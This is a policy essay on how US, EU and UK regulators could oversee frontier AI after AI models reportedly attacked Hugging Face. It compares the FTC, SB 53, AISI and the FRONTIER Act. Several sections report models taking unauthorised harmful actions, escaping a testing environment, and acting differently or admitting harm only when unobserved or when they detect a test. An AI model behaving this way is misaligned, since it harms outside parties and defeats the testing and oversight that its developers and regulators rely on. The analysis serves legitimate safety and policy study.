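The FTC's authority is limited to protecting consumers. A company acts deceptively if it misleads them. It acts unfairly if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The commission can act before anyone is hurt if injury is likely, but a court might not consider a 5% chance of catastrophe likely. If a company used a superhuman system only for its own research, the system would have no customers for the company to mislead.

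Rules about released products may similarly fail to cover models that companies use only internally. The European Union's AI Office has had powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies, because it mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. Axios reports that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model for internal use only.

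Under SB 53, California asks large developers for regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But the state has to trust those summaries, and compliance with the rest of the law is uncertain. At a hearing in August, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had released models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

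### Crimes without a criminal

Many misuse policies target people who have decided to do harm. Companies refuse dangerous requests and ban suspicious customers, DNA suppliers check who is ordering, and prosecutors pursue hackers. None of these measures would identify a model acting on its own inside the company that built it.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face attack, it would probably count as cyber-espionage and lead to an indictment or sanctions. But the main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally gain access without authorisation, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

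Investigators can still ask whether the company was careless, as they do after a factory explosion. Finding out why the system acted as it did is harder, because its account may be unreliable. In July Anthropic reported that its models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that conclusion, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

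### Tests that a model can recognise

A misuse test measures what a model can do for someone who wants its help. Such a test would still be useful for a more capable system, at least until the system could do every task in it. AISI grades its hacking tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them. These tasks are already becoming too easy for the best models, and AISI can't use this method to grade tasks that no human expert can do.

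To assess the risk of loss of control, testers need to know what a system will do without being asked. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed that Mythos 5 would behave as it did. When Anthropic later simulated the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. If a model can tell that it is being tested, the test can't establish whether it would also have attacked a real company or was only playing along with an exercise.

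Karnofsky fears that a model may behave unusually well during a test because it detects signs that someone is watching. A test result is evidence about real behaviour only if the model would act the same way outside the test.

Making tests more realistic is dangerous, and a fully realistic test of a superhuman system could itself cause a disaster. Four of Anthropic's incidents happened during safety tests, as did the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access when the model took unauthorised actions.

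Experimenting on a model is more promising than examining it. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from partway through the incident, altered the evidence it saw and watched whether its actions changed. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Government testers could run such experiments if they had the original transcripts and could rerun the model at will. Few have that access, and they don't need it to run a classified hacking benchmark.

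### What Britain's institute kept

Britain's AISI is the best example of an office that works on both misuse and loss of control. It kept working on loss of control after the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Two months later it published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. In July it launched the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million for outside research.

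The institute's work on misuse also overlaps with its work on loss of control, since agents in one of its hacking tests sometimes attacked targets that nobody had given them. Engineers who can build a realistic company network for a model to break into can use much the same skills to test whether the model goes outside that network.

AISI's example is encouraging for people who favour concrete-risk framing, because its narrower public purpose did not stop the research they care about. But AISI was founded with specialists who already worried about advanced AI, and a fraud office without such staff would be unlikely to start studying alignment on its own.

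The British government also gave AISI no legal power to demand a model or block its release. If its scientists concluded that a system was too dangerous to run, they could not stop the company from running it.

### Who could order a halt

Existing powers to stop an AI company mostly apply to products. The European Commission can make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The American export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June also restricted who could use a finished model. But a ban on sales wouldn't stop a company from using a superhuman system to design its successor.

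The FTC might get further. It can ask a court to stop a company that is breaking consumer law or is about to, and in 2021 it made a photo app called Everalbum delete facial-recognition models built with users' pictures. Such an order would apply whether or not the company sold the model. But the commission would need to prove a violation, which takes time. It began this investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and was still collecting evidence in late October. That may be too slow to stop agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, which carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours.

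The most significant halt of 2026 was voluntary. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The pause would last until OpenAI itself was confident that it had better safeguards.

### Are these first steps in the right direction?

Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue for starting with present harms partly because the laws can be amended later and partly because the powers they create could also help with other risks. For example, rules against today's harms might require the government to screen models before release, which would also help it catch more dangerous systems. They see little reason to think that acting on one kind of risk hinders acting on another.

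Ziosi and many co-authors made a more cautious version of the argument in November 2026, with a year of experience to draw on. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" because it produces evidence about AI's risks that legislators need before they can write sensible, stricter rules. They also say that California will have to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research entirely and may then advance very quickly, but SB 53 was not designed for that.

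Events after the break-ins lend some support to offices built for concrete harms. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Newsom revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. Building on an existing law and office is easier than starting with nothing, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that signing the 2024 bill would have advanced the state's AI policy by about two years.

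But it took an attack, rather than any reports companies may have filed under SB 53, to produce these changes. The first-steps argument works well when early failures are visible and survivable, as these were. It can't be relied on if the failure that finally persuades legislators can't be undone.

Speed is another problem. After Newsom signed SB 53, nearly 14 months passed before his office announced next steps on mandatory standards. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about eightfold in that time.

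Better testing and faster reporting would not answer Soares's deeper objection. He thinks superintelligence will kill everyone if any company builds it, and that governments therefore have to stop companies from building it. Governments would have to limit development, for example by capping the size of training runs and inspecting data centres to enforce the cap, probably under an agreement with China. A misuse office has no mandate to impose such limits, and its job is done once a model's safeguards work.

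People who think careful companies can build superhuman systems safely would see it as progress when an office goes from reading summaries to inspecting models and ordering fixes. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether superhuman AI can be made safe at all, which evidence about incident reports will not settle.

Even so, a government that decided to limit development would need some of what these offices are learning. Anthropic now says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI. To verify that a company had slowed down, someone would have to go through its records, question its employees and recognise a training run disguised as something else. The FTC's lawyers can already question employees, and AISI's staff are familiar with the internals of frontier models. But neither office has a legal mandate to look for companies that exceed a limit on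 development.

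## Legal design that lets a regulator adapt

The FTC and AISI can gain new legal powers only if legislators grant them, and legislators are slow. One remedy is to write a law that lets officials adjust parts of it. But that flexibility also gives officials room to overreach and companies a chance to get rules weakened without a public vote.

The most detailed federal attempt is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive incident reports and license outside assessors. In early September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

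### Purposes and definitions

A broad purpose clause gives a regulator a general aim, such as protecting public safety, so it can deal with dangers legislators didn't foresee. The EU's AI Act comes close to having one. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. The European Commission could try to apply that definition to AI systems that gradually took over an economy, a case the American state laws don't cover. But companies can't easily tell what such a broad law requires, and a hostile official can use it to object to almost anything.

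Under the FRONTIER Act's own general standard, assessors must judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test could apply to a superhuman system, but it might permit a terrible gamble. Suppose a company expects its model to save 10 million lives through medical research, and there is a 0.1% chance that the model will kill all 8 billion people. The expected death toll is 8 million, so the model would pass if assessors simply compared expected deaths with expected lives saved.

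The bill otherwise uses the states' definition of catastrophic risk, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It adds help with cyber weapons to that definition, so it would probably cover an attack the states' definitions leave out, such as a $2 billion attack on hospitals that a person directed step by step.

Laws differ in who can revise such definitions. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who is covered. The yearly review need not cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so it need not consider the change that the attack on Hugging Face most obviously suggested. Only the legislature can amend the law, and it can do so without a recommendation.

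New York gives its office more freedom. The New York State Senate text lets the office write rules to implement the law and consider extra reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as for information after an incident. From 2028 the office must also recommend updates to any part of the law. The office might use its rulemaking power to ask for reports of near misses, but a company could argue in court that this evades the legislature's definition of an incident.

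In Europe, the Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects, normally within three months. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be as dangerous as today's largest, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to cover it. This limit protects small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach. But if lobbyists win an increase, a later official might be unable to reverse it.

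| Law or bill | Can officials change who is covered? | Can they change which harms count? | Do developers pay for oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, only recommend | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, only recommend | No, only recommend | Yes, all costs |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in either direction | No, but the definition is broad | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Only by raising thresholds | No | Registration costs only |

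Leaving too much to later rules can stall a law. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a reading of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of an incident after four years. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by copying most definitions from the states and giving the Under Secretary 180 days to write the main rules, though agencies often miss such deadlines.

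### Reviews and information

Scheduled reviews force officials to reconsider rules that everyone has got used to. The Under Secretary would have to review the rules for companies' safety frameworks every year and the thresholds every two years. Two years is a long time when models' hacking abilities are improving as fast as AISI estimates. When reviewing the thresholds, the Under Secretary would also consider only whether an increase is warranted. Companies will probably send more lawyers and data to these reviews than anyone else, so frequent reviews can create more opportunities to weaken the rules.

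Officials can't review much without information. The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident need not involve any harm. One is loss of control of a frontier model, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack if its experimental models were above the compute threshold.

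The largest companies would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Under Secretary. These assessors would have access to records, staff and systems, including models used internally, and would report at least every six months. Officials could read the unredacted reports, whereas California receives only summaries.

The scheme's weak point is the assessors' independence, because the companies they assess would choose and pay them. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the assessors were independent of the AI industry. However, an assessor would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if it had been careless, unless it had committed wilful misconduct. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) supported an earlier version of the scheme, arguing that private assessors are more agile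 than a federal regulator. The July bill supports that aim by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete.

The duties also depend on a company's revenue and AI spending. A company must hire an assessor only if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The lighter duty to publish a safety framework applies only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue over that period. As with SB 53's revenue test, a well-funded laboratory with no sales would be exempt from these duties, although it would still have to report incidents and obey emergency orders.

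Employees are another source of information, one the company doesn't control. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Most of the frontier AI frameworks in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* do protect whistleblowers.

### Money and staff

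An office that depends on yearly appropriations can lose its budget if it angers an influential legislator. New York avoids this by dividing all the direct and indirect costs of its office among large developers. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies paid equal shares, each would owe $2 million, a negligible expense for any of the leading developers.

The fees in July's FRONTIER Act would cover only the cost of registering developers, and the bill authorises no particular sum for the federal AI testing centre. Its predecessor, June's draft Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Even when a bill authorises a sum, Congress still has to appropriate the money.

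Fees can make a regulator dependent on the companies it regulates. Since 1992, drug companies have paid for much of the Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. Reviews became faster, but critics reasonably worry about the influence this arrangement gives the companies. A fee that companies can't bargain over, such as New York's, is safer.

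Funding also helps only if the office can hire people who understand frontier models, and those people can earn far more at an AI company. A law can offer higher pay and faster recruitment than the civil service usually allows. An examiner who hopes to work at OpenAI may be lenient with it, but a long ban on taking such jobs would discourage good applicants. The FRONTIER Act contains no special hiring provisions. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the Act for establishing the whole office through one line in the definitions, which requires the Commerce Secretary to appoint an Under Secretary.

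### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power American regulators now lack. The order would normally also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

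The timetable is tight. Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March. It lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while it is in force. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If the company asks on 11 March and the Secretary decides on 10 April, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses the deadline, a new provisional order must rest on materially different facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly with a new finding each time.

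A vindictive Secretary could do a lot of damage in 45 days. Courts could review the provisional order in that time only on constitutional grounds, and the Secretary would not need the agreement of the Under Secretary, who is supposed to provide the expertise. Still, this process is more orderly than the government's treatment of Anthropic in June. The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could get around this by giving another reason, such as trade policy.

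The power may also come too late. The Hugging Face attack probably would not have justified an order, because the harm was too small. For lesser problems, an assessor can recommend corrections, and the company must explain within 14 days what it will do. The bill penalises a company for failing to reply, but leaves later rules to set when the company must make the correction. Trahan's November revisions, on near misses, deception and corrective orders, concern this gap between receiving a warning and being able to act on it.

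Others in Congress wanted to go further after the July attack. A separate bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

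### Expiry dates and preemption

An expiry date makes legislators decide whether a law still works, but it also lets opponents end the law by doing nothing. In July 2023 Congress let the authority expire for its programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists, although nobody had shown that the danger had passed. Federal inspectors lost their power to enforce the programme.

An expiry date on preemption would let states regulate AI again if Congress had not updated its rules by then. The June draft would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

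States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names existing frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

This could freeze a definition that later proves too narrow. In 2026, the federal bill would require companies to report more than the states do. But suppose it is clear by 2030 that companies should also report some kind of failure that the federal definition omits. The Under Secretary couldn't change the definition and California couldn't require the reports itself, so both would have to wait for Congress to act.

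The bill would leave a gap from the start, because its incident-reporting duties apply only to frontier developers, while its ban on state reporting rules covers incidents involving any "AI model". If terrorists misused a biology model trained with 10^24 operations, federal law would not require its developer to report the attack, and a state couldn't pass a law requiring AI developers to report it. A state could still apply a general law that didn't single out AI developers, such as one requiring all biotechnology companies to report accidents.

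Preemption would also prevent further state experiments like the ones that produced the federal bill. New York copied California's definition, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June federal draft closely followed the state laws.

Supporters reply that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules for the same model, and that states would keep their power over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. State attorneys general could also receive the federal reports and enforce the law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan reports that the consumer group Public Knowledge backed the bill after its sponsors narrowed the preemption.

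The SAFE AI Act takes the opposite approach. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft by 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" that states could build on, and "built to adapt as the technology changes". It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with penalties and emergency powers. A floor is the simplest protection against a frozen definition, since a state could act when Congress didn't, but companies would face more complicated compliance. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other signatories also asked for a federal floor, with government-set safety standards.

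The Senate talks centred on a duty of care, a general duty to design AI products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan, the government could also block the release of certain unsafe models, companies could challenge a block in federal court, and the law would override state AI laws. No text had appeared by mid-September, and the talks stalled later that month.

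A duty of care adapts well because what counts as reasonable care changes as people learn more. But companies can't be sure what it requires until courts have decided some cases, which usually happens after the harm. The duty's scope would depend on how catastrophic risk is defined. Senator Cruz described the aim as addressing biological or nuclear threats. If the final text covered only those threats and overrode state laws on everything else, it would remove the states' rules on loss of control without replacing them. The power to block releases also wouldn't cover internal use.

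### How drug regulation grew

Those who hope for later expansion often think of a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration. The 1906 drug law banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines but let companies sell medicines without showing they were safe. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on mislabelling did not cover false claims that a medicine could cure cancer. Congress amended the law the next year, but prosecutors then had to prove that the seller meant to defraud.

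A replacement bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937, a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold the medicine without testing its safety. The medicine killed more than 100 people. Officials could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938, Congress required companies to provide evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

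Officials extended this law somewhat without a disaster, using its labelling provisions to make some drugs prescription-only more than a decade before Congress wrote that category into the statute. But a drug could still go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked for more evidence, which restarted the 60-day period. Her caution spared the United States most of the severe birth defects that thalidomide caused in thousands of children elsewhere.

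Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices, and his bill was in trouble until the thalidomide scandal saved it. From 1962, companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

Disasters therefore prompted Congress to expand the law in both 1938 and 1962, but much of the content came from earlier preparation, because legislators had bills ready and people at the agency knew what was missing. This somewhat supports building AI offices early. However, moving from the 1906 law to safety checks before sale took 32 years and more than 100 deaths, and the country easily survived both scandals. People who fear superintelligence can't count on having that much time or on surviving a disaster.

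The FRONTIER Act's history looks similar so far. Obernolte and Trahan had already published a draft of nearly 300 pages in June, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. They introduced the revised bill in the week the Hugging Face attack became public, and their co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited a model that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, according to Trahan's office. The incident gave the bill's supporters a stronger argument, but it did not lead to a quick vote.

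### How nuclear oversight grew

Nuclear power is a better example of what legal design can do. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued for years that the commission put promotion ahead of safety. In 1974 Congress split the agency and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, five years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the country's worst commercial reactor accident.

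The new commission had inherited a broad duty to protect public health and safety, and a licensing power to enforce it. After the accident made reform urgent, the commission changed operator training, control-room design and emergency planning, largely with powers it already had. It didn't have to wait for Congress to redefine what it regulated.

The FRONTIER Act would put its safety office inside the Commerce Department, whose main job is promoting American business. The Commerce Secretary would decide on emergency orders while also being judged on whether American AI companies stayed ahead. The 1974 split of the Atomic Energy Commission suggests that legislators should separate regulation from promotion, preferably before companies and officials become too close.

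### The danger of locking in the wrong framework

Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan*, warns that legislators who act too early may lock in the wrong framework. They have to choose what to measure and whom to regulate while the technology is still changing, and some people then benefit from keeping those choices in place. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, licensed assessors would earn their living from the system the law set up. Large companies that had already paid to comply might defend rules that kept smaller rivals out.

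Some historical evidence supports this warning. The makers of dubious medicines had adapted to the 1906 law and resisted its replacement. Nuclear regulation, by contrast, may have been too strict, making new reactors so slow and expensive to build that the country burned more coal. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

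But waiting also makes existing arrangements harder to change. Without a statute, federal officials have relied on phone calls to chief executives, export controls and a framework that the public can't read. Each company has learned to deal with the White House in its own way, and those that benefit have little reason to want a law.

Ball's warning applies more to some provisions than to others. Permanent preemption is hard to undo because it stops states from trying alternatives that might work better. A threshold that officials can only raise is also hard to undo. A duty to keep records and report failures is much easier to replace, and legislators can learn from the records and reports what the next law should contain. A legislature that takes both superintelligence and Ball's objection seriously could start with strong rights to information and well-paid experts, put an expiry date on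 any preemption, and let officials raise or lower technical thresholds.
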